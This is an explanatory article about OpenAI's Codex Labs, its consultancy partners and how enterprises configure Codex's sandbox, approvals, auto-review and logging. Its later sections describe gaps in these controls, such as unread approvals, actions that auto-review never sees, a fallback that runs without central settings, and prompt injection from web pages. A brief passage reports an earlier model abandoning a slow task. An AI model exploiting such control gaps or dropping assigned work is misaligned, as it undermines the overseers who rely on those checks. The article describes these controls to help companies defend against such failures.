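# Codex Labs and OpenAI's consultancy partnerships

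## What OpenAI announced in April 2026

On 21 April 2026, OpenAI announced two ways of getting Codex, its AI system for writing, reviewing and changing software, into large organisations. The first is Codex Labs, a programme of workshops and working sessions in which OpenAI's specialists go into a customer's organisation and help its teams use Codex. The second is partnerships with seven consulting and technology-services firms that will deploy Codex for their own clients: Accenture, Capgemini, CGI, Cognizant, Infosys, PwC and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS).

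In *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026), OpenAI gave a shortage of capacity as its reason. It said demand was "outpacing our ability to help enterprises adopt Codex" as quickly as they wanted. This is plausible, since Codex had just passed four million weekly users. But OpenAI didn't publish a waiting list or say how many specialists it had available, so outsiders can't tell how big the shortage was.

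The seven firms will help clients find worthwhile uses for Codex at every stage of software work, from design to maintenance, and move those uses from limited trials into daily business use. They are also using Codex on their own work, partly to develop methods they can reuse across clients. In a testimonial for the announcement, Accenture's chief AI officer, Lan Guan, said staff were getting from written requirements to working solutions "in hours, not weeks", but named no project and gave no measurements.

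OpenAI also listed companies that already used Codex. Virgin Atlantic was using it to extend its automated tests, Ramp to speed up code review, Notion to build features, Cisco to understand large, interconnected codebases, and Rakuten to respond to incidents. These examples are evidence of demand for Codex, but they are little evidence about Codex Labs. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that Cisco, Ramp and Rakuten had all rolled Codex out to their developers by early March. Codex Labs launched some weeks later.

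### What Codex does

Older AI coding tools mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Codex is a coding agent, which means it carries out whole tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes this process as a loop. Codex calls an AI model, performs whatever action the model's output indicates, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. The loop stops when the task is complete or the user cancels it.

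In one of the manual's examples, a settings screen has a bug. A user switches on "Enable alerts", clicks "Save" and sees the message "Saved", but after a page refresh the switch is off again. The engineer types out these steps for Codex and adds that the fix should be small and must not change the format other programs use to exchange data with this one. If feasible, Codex should also add a regression test, an automatic check that fails if the bug returns.

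Codex starts by running the application and reproducing the fault, so that it can later test whether a repair works. It looks for the code that handles saving, investigates any errors it triggers along the way, and proposes a patch. Then it repeats the original steps to see whether the switch now stays on, and runs the project's style checks and the smallest relevant set of tests. The engineer gets a report of those checks and a diff, which shows line by line what Codex removed and added. The engineer reads the diff and comments on any line that looks wrong, and Codex can take the comment as its next instruction. The engineer then decides whether to accept the change.

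Many companies make that decision through a pull request, a formal proposal to merge a change into the shared code. In *AI for your engineering team’s most ambitious work*, OpenAI pitches Codex to engineering managers as covering everything from the reported problem to the tested pull request, while engineers "stay in control of what ships".

The settings-screen bug is an easy case because the engineer can start the application with one command and reproduce the fault on demand, and the project already has tests. OpenAI warns in the manual that many quality problems are really setup problems, such as Codex starting in the wrong folder, lacking permission to write files, or having no connection to a tool it needs. A small team can often fix these itself. In a large company, the code may belong to one department, the permissions to another and the test system to an outside contractor, and someone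 has to get all three to cooperate before Codex can fix anything.

### Why OpenAI turned to systems integrators

Systems integrators are firms that other organisations pay to build, connect and run their computer systems. OpenAI calls the biggest ones global systems integrators, or GSIs. A large part of their work is getting separate systems to work together. For example, an insurer that buys a new program for handling claims has to link it to the customer database, the payment system and the staff directory, which may come from three different suppliers. It also has to move the old records across, satisfy the regulator and teach several thousand people to work differently. Few insurers employ enough engineers to do all this and keep everything else running, so they hire an integrator, which may well stay for years to run the new system.

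When a new product comes along, the integrator already has a contract with the client and knows its systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI recruits Cognizant and CGI to take Codex into enterprise software shops* (2026) argues, roughly, that OpenAI's own sales staff can reach companies with strong engineering teams, but that rollouts in regulated businesses, or in businesses with a lot of old software, need compliance knowledge and organisational work that consultancies can supply at scale.

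Established software companies have long sold this way. Salesforce, Workday, Microsoft and ServiceNow all depend on integrators to help market and install their products, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini to push its Frontier*. In *New tech, same enterprise playbook*, Constellation Research expected AI companies to need integrators too, because AI agents require knowledge of a client's processes and connections to its systems: "Vendors need the partner ground game." Later in the year, when OpenAI had begun to build its own deployment force, the analyst firm Forrester still judged in *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy* that OpenAI needed service providers to reach scale.

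The drawback for OpenAI, as Constellation Research pointed out, is that its closest rival, Anthropic, had the same consulting partners, as did Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI announced no exclusivity in April. The consultancies also have a conflict of interest. Kahn reported that investors had marked down the shares of business-software companies, partly for fear that customers would use tools like Codex to write their own programs instead of renting them. An integrator that earns fees from installing Salesforce could lose some of that business by promoting Codex. The Next Web suggested watching how far the integrators shift work away from older vendors, which seems a better test of their commitment than the announcement.

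### From a reseller deal to the Codex partnerships

OpenAI had sold through a consultancy before. On 29 May 2024, PwC (2024) announced that its American and British firms had signed an agreement making PwC the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations, and its largest user. CIO Dive reported that PwC planned to give the product to more than 100,000 of its own employees and that clients could buy access through PwC. The deal already reflected the idea that a consultancy should use the product first and then draw on that experience to sell it. But ChatGPT Enterprise was a simpler product than Codex, because a company can give its employees chatbot accounts without giving the chatbot access to the programs that run the business, which Codex is meant to change.

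OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025 and released a desktop app for it on 2 February 2026, initially for Macs. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes how a developer could now run several agents at once, each on an isolated copy of the code so that they didn't overwrite one another's work, and review each agent's changes separately. The company argued that the main difficulty had shifted from what agents could do to how people could direct and supervise them. That is at least as much an organisational problem as a software one, and consultancies sell help with organisational problems.

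Three days later, OpenAI announced Frontier, a platform on which companies can build, run and manage many kinds of AI agents. According to OpenAI (2026), Frontier connects a company's data stores, customer records and internal applications so that every agent works from the same information, and it gives each agent its own identity and explicit permissions. An agent might handle a customer's complaint by looking up the customer's record, checking the company's policy and filing the update, passing the case to a person only when necessary.

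The agreements to sell and install Frontier followed on 23 February. OpenAI made these agreements, called the Frontier Alliances, with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. In *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), OpenAI said the obstacle to getting value from AI was how organisations build and run agents, not the intelligence of the models. Each consultancy would set up a dedicated practice and train staff for certification on OpenAI's technology. The consultancies would work alongside OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, who build systems inside customers' organisations. OpenAI would give the consultancies technical resources, a view of its product plans and access to its product and research teams.

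The Frontier Alliances and the Codex partnerships are easy to confuse because Accenture and Capgemini belong to both. McKinsey and BCG belong only to the Frontier Alliances, while CGI, Cognizant, Infosys, PwC and TCS joined with Codex. Frontier is a platform for managing agents throughout a business, and Codex is an agent OpenAI built for software work. The role of the two strategy firms, McKinsey and BCG, differs most clearly from the Codex work, because they advise executives on where to use agents and how to reorganise around them. Accenture and Capgemini also give that kind of advice, but they connect Frontier to the client's data and systems as well, which is fairly similar to what all seven Codex firms do for software teams. The Next Web called the Codex programme the more targeted of the two, focused on engineering and delivery.

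### The turn to business customers

OpenAI's priorities changed between February and April. In mid-March The Wall Street Journal reported on a company-wide meeting where Fidji Simo, head of OpenAI's applications business, told staff that they could not miss the moment "because we are distracted by side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* lists the video generator Sora, a web browser, hardware, and shopping features for ChatGPT as projects OpenAI had been pursuing alongside its main products. Simo called Anthropic's gains among business customers a "wake-up call". By then OpenAI had also begun placing engineers with consulting firms and corporate partners, so the April programme gave existing work a name and a list of members.

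By April, OpenAI had scaled back or shut down projects including Sora, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. As recently as February, the company had been using Sora to advertise Codex; Fortune (2026) reported that four engineers had used Codex to build the Android version of the Sora app in 28 days.

OpenAI had to catch up with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Kahn credited Claude Code and Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, for the company's inroads into the business market over the previous year. Anthropic was courting consultancies too. In March it had committed $100 million to its own partner network, as the trade publication CRN recalled in *Channel Superstar Colleen Kapase Joins OpenAI To Lead ‘Epic’ Go-To-Market Model*. OpenAI explained the April announcement only by excess demand, but strong competition is another explanation. Both can be true, because a company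 that can't serve its customers fast enough has more reason to worry when a rival can. In November, EconoTimes, citing Reuters in *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), still described OpenAI as promoting Codex to compete with Anthropic for business clients.

Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told The Wall Street Journal on the day of the announcement that the consultancies would help OpenAI reach more potential business customers than it could alone. Dresser, who had run the workplace-messaging company Slack before joining OpenAI in December 2025, said they would also go beyond updating code and introduce Codex "into every single line of business". PYMNTS, in *OpenAI Taps Consultants to Help Land Enterprise AI Clients*, gave the examples of marketing, finance and sales, where coding agents were less common.

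This goes further than the role OpenAI's announcement gave the partners, which was to deploy Codex across the software development lifecycle. It also weakens the distinction between the two sets of partnerships. If Codex is for finance and sales departments as well, it begins to overlap with Frontier, and Dresser told the Journal that both products were meant to automate parts of all knowledge work. The ambition has some technical basis. An agent that can write and run code can also use code to fill in a spreadsheet or pull figures out of a sales database, and OpenAI reported that teams were already using Codex to draft briefs, plans and checklists. But nearly all the named customers in the April post were examples of software work, so the wider use was still mostly a plan. On 13 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that Dali Rajic would replace Dresser as chief revenue officer.

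OpenAI hired Colleen Kapase as vice president of strategic global partnerships and ecosystems. She left Google Cloud in March and also announced her appointment on 21 April, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Taps Former Google Cloud Lead for Partnerships Role* (2026). She had run partner programmes at Google Cloud and, before that, at the data company Snowflake, so she knew how to sell software through other firms, known in the industry as "the channel". CRN treated her hiring and the Codex partnerships as parts of a single push. She still held the post in November, when Haranas (2026) interviewed her for *OpenAI Channel Chief*, and was by then running the much larger partner programme that OpenAI had opened over the summer.

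### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI listed seven partners, and Dresser repeated the same seven in a LinkedIn post, but early reports disagreed about who they were. The Next Web named only Cognizant and CGI, and called them the first two. The list was probably short because both firms had put out their own announcements that day, and Cognizant (2026) described itself as one of "a select group of partners" without naming the others. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI expands its business-to-business footprint*, a machine-translated article, listed KPMG, which OpenAI had not named, instead of Capgemini. In a later post about a Gartner report, OpenAI mentioned six of the firms and left out CGI, but it introduced them with "including", so the omission is not evidence that CGI had dropped out.

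OpenAI published no financial terms for the partnerships in April. It did not disclose whether the consultancies pay full price for the Codex they use internally or get it at a discount, whether they earn a commission when a client signs up, or whether OpenAI pays them anything. It gave no price for a Codex Lab, and interested companies had to fill in a form or ask their contact at OpenAI. It also did not explain how it had chosen the seven firms.

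OpenAI set no public targets. The closest it came was a line at the top of the announcement about bringing Codex to "thousands of engineering organizations", but it gave no date and did not define what would count as bringing Codex to an organization. OpenAI had described the Frontier Alliances as multi-year partnerships, but it gave no duration for the Codex agreements.

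## What happens in a Codex Lab

After a Codex Lab, the customer's teams should be able to keep using Codex without OpenAI's help. Most public information about the format comes from OpenAI's April announcement and its sign-up page, *Bring Codex Labs to your company*. OpenAI gives no timetable in either, so the order of the steps may vary between customers.

### From the request to the plan

OpenAI promises demonstrations tailored to how a company's teams "build, review, debug, document, and ship software", so after the company requests a Lab, the two presumably choose which teams will attend and what they will work on.

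A tailored demonstration can expose problems that a general one would miss. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI held a public webinar for startups, also called Codex Lab. An engineer called Derek showed Codex working on a mock furniture shop, but part of the demonstration stalled because Symphony, a program that assigns tasks to Codex agents, lacked the key it needed to connect to the task list. If this happened on a customer's own systems, the team would have found a problem it had to fix anyway before using Codex every day.

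OpenAI also offers guidance for developers, reviewers, technical leads and "internal champions". Developers have to learn to describe tasks well. Derek advised giving Codex a goal, the relevant context, any constraints, and a way to check its work and tell when it has finished. Reviewers have more code to review, which is partly why Derek preferred small, well-defined tasks to ones that run for 24 hours. Technical leads have to decide which work is suitable for Codex. A champion is an employee who encourages colleagues to use Codex and helps them when they get stuck, so the role probably matters most after OpenAI's staff have left.

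In the working sessions, teams bring real questions and try Codex on practical cases. OpenAI also offers to help them redesign their workflows, connect Codex to their existing tools and extend its use across the organisation. OpenAI's description includes "knowledge workflows", so a Lab may not be only for programmers.

OpenAI doesn't publish a list of deliverables. It promises "next steps your team can act on", and in April it said the goal was to move from early use to repeatable deployment. So a customer should probably finish with at least one task that its own staff have done with Codex, written instructions for repeating it, a few people who can teach others, and a plan for the next teams. The customer shouldn't expect a finished piece of software.

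### An invented example: tests at a bank

The bank in this example is fictional, though Virgin Atlantic was using Codex for the same purpose, according to OpenAI.

One of the bank's teams maintains the program that sets payment dates for customers' standing orders. The program's automated tests run only 30% of its lines (a figure programmers call test coverage), so developers are nervous about changing anything. In the Lab, the team chooses the narrow task of having Codex write tests for the part of the program that handles weekends and public holidays.

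On the first attempt, Codex writes 40 tests, all 40 pass, and coverage of that part rises to 85%. Two developers and a reviewer then read the tests with an OpenAI engineer and find that 28 are good, but nine check only that the program returns a date, not that the date is right.

The remaining three tests are worse because they require the wrong payment date. The bank's rule is to pay on the next working day if a payment falls due on a weekend or holiday. The program moves a payment due on Saturday 2 May 2026 to Monday 4 May, which is a public holiday in England, when it should move it to Tuesday 5 May. Codex didn't have the written rule, so it inferred the expected dates from the program. If the team had accepted these tests, anyone who later fixed the bug would have seen them fail and might have put the bug back.

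For the second attempt, the team gives Codex the payment rules and the holiday calendar, and asks it to write tests for one rule at a time. Codex must not change the payment program. Each test must name the rule it checks. A developer deliberately breaks some of the rules in a copy of the program to check that the tests fail when they should. This time the test for 2 May correctly fails on the real program, and a developer fixes the bug in a separate pull request.

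The team then writes down its method. It puts rules for Codex in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions kept with the code. It also writes a one-page guide for people that explains how to choose a task, which documents to supply and what a reviewer should look for.

The team's champion takes both to the team that calculates mortgage interest. Most of the method works there, but the mortgage tests need a database that Codex can't reach, and the bank's security department has to decide whether to allow access. The bank learns more about whether the method can be repeated from this team than from the first, because this team works without an OpenAI engineer present.

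### The staff who run it

Codex deployment engineers are the OpenAI employees most likely to run the Labs. OpenAI's job ads for these engineers don't mention Codex Labs, but the duties closely match the Labs' work, and Derek belongs to the same group.

OpenAI's *Codex Deployment Engineer* advertises a post in San Francisco that pays $197,000 to $278,000 plus equity. The engineer is the main technical expert on Codex for several customers. The work includes leading large workshops and hands-on sessions, building demonstrations and sample systems, and advising on security and model configuration. OpenAI asks for at least five years' experience in technical consulting or similar work. The engineer works with the sales, product and engineering teams, so OpenAI probably sees the role partly as a way to sell more Codex.

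OpenAI's *Manager, AI Deployment Engineering*, a job listing for London or Munich, describes a manager who decides how these engagements run and turns what works into standard playbooks. OpenAI will judge the manager by how many systems reach production, whether developers keep using Codex, and whether the methods can be repeated elsewhere. *Applied AI Engineer, Codex*, a listing for Tokyo, sets a similar standard, defining success as "not simply successful demonstrations or enablement activity". This standard seems right to me for Labs too, since people can enjoy a workshop and then go back to working as before.

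The engineers also report customers' problems to the teams that build Codex. Derek gave an example in the webinar. Users had complained that GPT-5.4, an earlier model behind Codex, sometimes stopped watching a slow background task after about ten minutes and asked them to report back when it was done. OpenAI traced this to a part of the training that had put the model under time pressure, and corrected it in GPT-5.5.

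On the sign-up page, OpenAI promises "certified partners" as well as its own experts. When it discussed Labs in April, it mentioned only its own experts. So a consultancy may help run a Lab, but OpenAI hasn't said which partners qualify or whether a partner can run one alone.

### Whether OpenAI "embeds" its engineers

Reuters' *OpenAI leans on global consultancies to expand Codex use in large companies* described Codex Labs as a programme that would "place OpenAI specialists directly inside customer organizations". This is close to OpenAI's wording, but it could suggest that engineers work at the customer's offices for months. OpenAI described workshops and working sessions, and did not promise long-term placements.

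The word "embed" has some basis, since OpenAI's San Francisco advertisement expects the engineer to be "embedding deeply" with customers. But an engineer with several customers can't be with all of them full time. More likely, the engineer gets to know a customer over a long period and visits for particular sessions.

According to OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for a London post, the engineer is responsible for finding out what the customer needs, designing and building a system, and getting it into production. The job involves up to 50% travel. In *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), Colin Jarvis, who leads these engineers, says they generally spend about half their time on the customer's site, and around 80% in Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

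Jarvis also described a project in Japan to move a customer's old applications to newer technology. An engineer there might spend one day asking the payments team what must not go wrong, the next writing tests based on the answers, and another writing the migration code. In a Lab, the customer's own developers would have to do most of this work after the sessions ended.

These projects can take months. ZenML's *Forward Deployed Engineering*, a software vendor's summary of an interview with Jarvis, describes a system that helps Morgan Stanley's financial advisers find research. OpenAI's engineers built the technical part in six to eight weeks, but needed another four months of trials and revisions before the advisers trusted it. In *Double-clicking on why forward deployed engineers will be key for agentic AI*, Jarvis told Md Nur about a broader project at a chip-design company, where the engineers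 identified 23 uses for AI. In May, OpenAI set up a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to do more of these longer projects (OpenAI, 2026).

The boundary is slightly unclear because the Tokyo engineers also build production systems, and a Lab could easily lead to a longer project. But nothing published gives a company that books a Lab reason to expect one.

### Whether a Lab produces a custom model

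OpenAI does not offer to train a model on a customer's code in its April announcement or on the sign-up page, so the claim that Codex Labs trains custom models is unsupported. Some descriptions of the programme do suggest that OpenAI or its partners will make a special version of Codex for each customer. *OpenAI Scales Codex to Enterprises via Major Partnerships* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, says of Codex that Accenture, PwC and Infosys will "customize it for proprietary codebases".

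A team can adapt Codex to its code by changing the information the model receives, without training the model. In the bank example, the team supplied payment rules and standing instructions.

OpenAI does use lessons from customers to improve its models, but through a separate process. On the Japanese project, the engineers noticed that a model kept making simple mistakes. Jarvis told Ojstersek that in such cases they tell researchers which type of task is going wrong, such as translating programs from the old language COBOL into Java, and ask for more training data of that type. They do this, rather than just pass on the customer's exact problem, to improve the model for every customer.

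### Evidence from actual Labs

No customer appears to have published a dated account of hosting a Codex Lab. The closest is a notice from UT Austin (2026) inviting staff in its Enterprise Technology department to a private Codex workshop on 16 September. OpenAI was to host the 90-minute session, which would include demonstrations relevant to the department's work. This sounds a lot like part of a Lab, but the university didn't use the name.

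Other events use the name but follow a different format. The May webinar lasted 45 minutes and drew hundreds of people from around the world, many of them startup founders. Its hosts referred to a previous session.

Eliza, a services firm that works with OpenAI, advertised a "Codex Lab" in San Francisco from 5:15 to 7:45 p.m. After a demonstration, participants had an hour to build something of their own, and the winner got an iPad. They had to bring their own Codex accounts and credits. Eliza's *Codex Lab* in New York was a similar public workshop, and Eliza also advertised events in Chicago and Austin. The listings give no year, so they don't show whether Eliza was using the name before OpenAI's April launch.

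OpenAI was already teaching this material before then. On 12 March, a Codex deployment engineer led a one-hour public session for OpenAI Academy on using Codex for testing, documentation and tidying up existing code. In April, OpenAI began offering to teach inside companies and apply the material to their own work.

OpenAI hasn't said what a Lab costs, how long one lasts, or how many it has held. It also hasn't said whether a customer must be a certain size or already pay for Codex. In its later post about the Gartner report, OpenAI listed Codex Labs among its recent improvements for large companies, but again gave no figures.

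## Connecting Codex to a large company's code and systems

In the bank example, the first team had to give Codex the payment rules, and the second had to get it access to a database. Much of the technical work that Labs and consultancies can help with is giving Codex the right code, information and permissions for each task. The company also needs to limit and check what Codex does with them.

### How Codex runs a task

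The harness is the program that runs Codex's loop of model calls and actions. It opens the files and runs the tests, because the AI model can't do either on its own. The harness also has to fit everything into the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. On long tasks it may replace earlier material with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. The summary can leave out a detail that matters later, which is another reason to keep tasks small.

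Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. On a developer's computer, the operating system enforces these limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default Codex can change files only in the project folder and a few temporary folders, and it can't use the network. Even in the project folder, it can't write to the part that holds the code's history.

A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex must stop and ask for permission. Usually it edits files and runs commands freely within the project, but asks before changing a file elsewhere or going online. Unlike the sandbox, approvals only work if someone reads each request, and a developer who gets 40 a day may stop reading them closely.

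OpenAI addresses this with auto-review, in which a second AI agent assesses approval requests. It checks for signs that Codex is about to leak data, search for passwords, weaken security or destroy something, and it refuses the most dangerous actions. If the reviewing agent fails, the action doesn't run. But auto-review covers only actions that already needed approval. Codex can still write a bad change inside the project folder without triggering it, and tests and human reviewers have to catch that.

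### Following one change through a company

Suppose that a fictional insurer wants its claims website to accept foreign phone numbers, and a developer gives the job to Codex.

Codex first needs the repository, which holds the project's code and its history. On the developer's computer, it can use the existing copy. In OpenAI's cloud, it makes its own copy from GitHub, a code-hosting service. *Codex CLI Enterprise Deployment* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, describes a connection that uses short-lived credentials and keeps the company's existing GitHub permissions, with a separate connector for companies that host GitHub themselves. An insurer that stores its code elsewhere may have more to do. Ona, which runs cloud workspaces for coding agents, said in a comparison with Codex that Codex's cloud tasks required GitHub. Ona was a competitor at the time, but OpenAI has since bought it.

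Access to one repository may not be enough. At this insurer, the website also sends phone numbers to a fraud-detection system, which another department maintains in a separate repository. Nobody has documented this connection, so the developer doesn't know about it and Codex has no information about it.

Next, Codex reads AGENTS.md, the project's file of standing instructions. OpenAI recommends that it cover how the folders are organised, how to run and test the program, what Codex must not do, and what counts as finished. A company can have a general file for the whole repository and more specific files that take priority in their subfolders. These files go out of date. If the insurer changed its test command last month and forgot to update AGENTS.md, Codex may run the wrong tests and report that they passed. OpenAI suggests keeping the file short and adding rules only after Codex repeats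 a mistake.

AGENTS.md is also only text in the model's input. An instruction not to touch customer records makes Codex less likely to touch them, but only permissions can prevent it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use whatever files, credentials and network its environment can reach. If the developer's project folder contains a password for the live claims database, a command Codex runs could find it, even though Codex doesn't need it to change a phone field.

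Permissions can also be too tight. In OpenAI's cloud, a setup stage can go online to install the software the project needs. OpenAI then removes any secrets the company supplied for setup, and the agent works offline unless the company chooses otherwise. This is sensible, but a test that needs a database password will fail even if the new code is right. Someone has to provide a harmless test database or accept that the test will run later, somewhere else.

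During the run, Codex finds the code that checks phone numbers, changes it, writes a test with a French number and runs the project's other tests. If it has internet access, it is also exposed to prompt injection, in which a web page contains text meant to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. When the developer opens a pull request, the insurer's own servers run the automatic tests again. The tests all pass because none covers the link to the fraud system.

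A reviewer might have caught this, especially one who had worked on fraud detection. But reviewers have limited time. If a department can review 25 pull requests a day and its developers now open 40 with Codex's help, the queue grows by 15 a day, or 75 in a working week. The reviewers can let the queue grow or read less carefully. Codex can do a first review, and OpenAI says Codex reviews every pull request at the company. That should catch some mistakes, but Codex can't identify a connection that isn't in the code or documents it has.

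The reviewer approves the change and the developer merges it. That night the fraud system rejects a file of claims because it accepts only 11-digit British numbers. If the change was small and separate from other work, the insurer can undo it quickly. To find out what happened, the insurer needs the pull request, the test results, the name of the person who started the task, and the instructions and approvals from the run. It has to arrange in advance to keep some of these records.

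### What administrators can control

An administrator at the insurer would start with sign-in. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* lists single sign-on, which lets employees use their normal company login, and SCIM, a standard way to add and remove accounts automatically as people join and leave. The account employees use also matters, because OpenAI may train models on conversations from personal Plus and Pro plans unless the user has turned this off. It doesn't train on business customers' data by default, as OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* explains. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company restricts its own employees' Codex logins to its workspace.

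Administrators can then give each role access to Codex on employees' computers, in OpenAI's cloud, or both. Cloud access is off by default for Enterprise workspaces. Permission to manage cloud environments shared across the workspace is separate and also off by default.

More detailed limits go in a file called requirements.toml. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which employees can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. This is a short requirements file for the insurer:

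```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]

[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["~/.ssh", "/**/*.env"]

[rules]
prefix_rules = [
  { pattern = [{ token = "git" }, { token = "push" }], decision = "prompt", justification = "Check the branch before pushing." },
]
```

The first line lets developers run Codex in read-only mode or with permission to change files in the workspace, but not without a sandbox. The second line stops them from switching off approval requests. The third limits web searches to OpenAI's stored index of pages, which reduces exposure to malicious text on live sites, though it doesn't remove the risk.

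Under `[permissions.filesystem]`, which groups settings about files, `deny_read` stops Codex from reading the .ssh folder, which usually holds keys for logging in to other computers, and any file whose name ends in .env, where programmers often keep passwords. On Windows, Codex's own file tools obey this rule, but commands it runs through the native Windows shell may not.

The `[rules]` section contains settings for commands, including a list called `prefix_rules`. The only rule in the list applies to any command that begins with `git push`, which sends changes to the shared repository. `prompt` makes Codex ask for approval first, and `justification` gives the reason.

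Storing these settings centrally mostly prevents individual developers from weakening them, though Vaughan goes slightly too far in arguing that it eliminates the problem. OpenAI explains that Codex keeps a temporary copy of the central settings on each computer, but runs without them if it has no valid copy and can't fetch a new one. A company can reduce this risk by also installing a requirements file directly on its computers, because Codex reads that file separately.

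Mistakes in group settings can be harder to notice. If an employee belongs to two groups with different rules, Codex applies only the first matching set and doesn't fill its gaps from the second. An administrator who puts sandbox limits in one group's rules and approval limits in another's could easily believe that a developer in both groups is subject to both limits.

The company can list the sites that Codex may and may not contact. OpenAI's own list allows Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's sites, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. OpenAI also lets Codex run some harmless commands without asking, such as those that list pull requests. This seems important for the approvals to work, since people are more likely to read requests when they are rare.

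Hooks are scripts that run at fixed points in Codex's work. A bank could use one to check every command for customer account numbers before Codex runs it. Administrators can make hooks compulsory, but OpenAI doesn't deliver the scripts to employees' computers, so each company has to install and update them itself. OpenAI is still adding to these controls. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Codex Enterprise* is for someone who will build hooks, plugins and administrative tools, and work with forward deployed engineers to turn what they learn from customers into general features.

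Some Codex tasks start automatically, such as a server's nightly checks. OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes credentials for these tasks, which belong to the user and workspace that created them. The company should know whose tokens its nightly jobs use before that person leaves. OpenAI is also testing workload identity federation, described in *Manage Codex workload identity with the Admin API*. In general, this technique lets a job prove its identity through the company's own systems, so nobody has to store a long-lasting password for it.

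One of a company's two main options for logs is to have Codex send a detailed record of each run, including approvals and the results of commands, to the company's own monitoring system. This is off by default, and even when it is on, Codex leaves out the text of users' prompts unless the company chooses to include it. OpenAI advises most customers to leave prompts out because they can contain source code and other sensitive data. But it records its own employees' prompts and uses them to work out whether a strange action was an attack, a mistake or something the employee asked for.

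The other option is OpenAI's Compliance API, which lets a company download records. OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, responses, users, times and models among them. The underlying log service keeps data for 30 days, according to OpenAI, so a company that must keep records for seven years has to download them regularly. OpenAI provides no measures of code quality, and it deliberately leaves out lines of code because counting them can reward the wrong behaviour.

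OpenAI's *Admin Setup* promises zero data retention for Codex's command-line version and code editor extension, but a more recent OpenAI help article lists use of both tools as covered by the Compliance API. The promise may apply only to certain systems or kinds of data, so a firm that has told its regulator that OpenAI keeps nothing should get the exact terms in writing.

### Where Codex can run

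Regulated firms often have to show where their data goes and who can see it. In *Ona is joining OpenAI*, Johannes Landgraf, a founder of Ona, argues that large companies move slowly because a wrong change can expose sensitive data or break a rule. These firms care where Codex runs its commands as well as where the model is hosted.

Codex Cloud copies a company's repository to a computer that OpenAI manages and works on it there. A large part of the appeal is that the task can continue after the employee closes their laptop.

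When Codex runs on a developer's own machine, the files stay there and commands run locally. But if it uses one of OpenAI's hosted models, the harness has to send that model the developer's instructions, the contents of relevant files and the output of commands. To fix one bug in a program of two million lines, Codex might send only a few files, but those files could contain the company's pricing formula.

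Some companies keep code off laptops by giving developers a workspace on a central computer. Developers use it over SSH, a secure connection from one machine to another. In its May post about the Gartner report, OpenAI (2026) listed Remote SSH for these managed environments among recent additions to Codex. Remote SSH keeps the files and commands on machines the company controls, but the model still runs elsewhere.

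The same post mentioned Codex on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from several companies, but didn't describe how it works. A firm that already keeps its systems with Amazon could find Codex much easier to approve this way, because it has already vetted the supplier. The model would still run in a data centre outside the firm's own buildings. OpenAI also listed support for use that complies with HIPAA, the American law on health information. That support could matter more to a hospital than the choice of data centre.

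The arrangement with the computer maker Dell sounds closest to running Codex entirely on a company's premises, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement that its models would run on Dell machines. On 18 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Codex would connect to the Dell AI Data Platform, which companies use to store and organise data on their own sites. OpenAI and Dell would also "explore" connecting Codex to the Dell AI Factory, Dell's equipment for running AI workloads. A Dell executive described this as deploying AI where the data is already stored. Unless its contract says otherwise, a customer should assume that the stored data can stay on site but that the parts Codex needs for a task go to a model elsewhere.

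Ona, formerly called Gitpod, offered a more complete solution to part of the problem. Its software creates workspaces for agents inside the customer's own cloud account, and by June its customers included the oldest bank in the United States and one of Europe's largest drug companies. OpenAI announced on 11 June that it was buying Ona, without disclosing the price, and the deal closed on 10 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud* presents trust as the main benefit to OpenAI.

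Before the deal, Ona had advertised that code "never leaves your perimeter" and that Codex could not run in a customer's private cloud. The criticism of Codex was fair at the time. But Ona also sent requests to AI models from suppliers the customer had approved, so some code had to leave the perimeter unless the model was inside it too. OpenAI described the same division when it announced the purchase, with agents working in the customer's cloud while OpenAI supplies "the intelligence and orchestration".

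Other suppliers wanted OpenAI to go further. Coder (2026), which sells software for running development environments, asked OpenAI to let companies run Codex's background agents on any infrastructure they trust. It argued that regulated organisations can't send code or secrets to an outside cloud. That claim is too broad, since Codex already had customers in regulated industries, and Coder would benefit from the change. Still, some firms do forbid sending code or secrets outside, and training in a Lab won't change that.

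OpenAI met part of this request on 10 September, when it opened the Codex harness to developers who want to build their own agents and let them choose where the agents' commands run (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes what happens if they choose their own machines. A small program on the customer's side runs commands and reads and writes files. It opens a connection to OpenAI, receives instructions from the harness and sends back the results, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to incoming connections. If the agent requests a file, though, the file's contents go to OpenAI.

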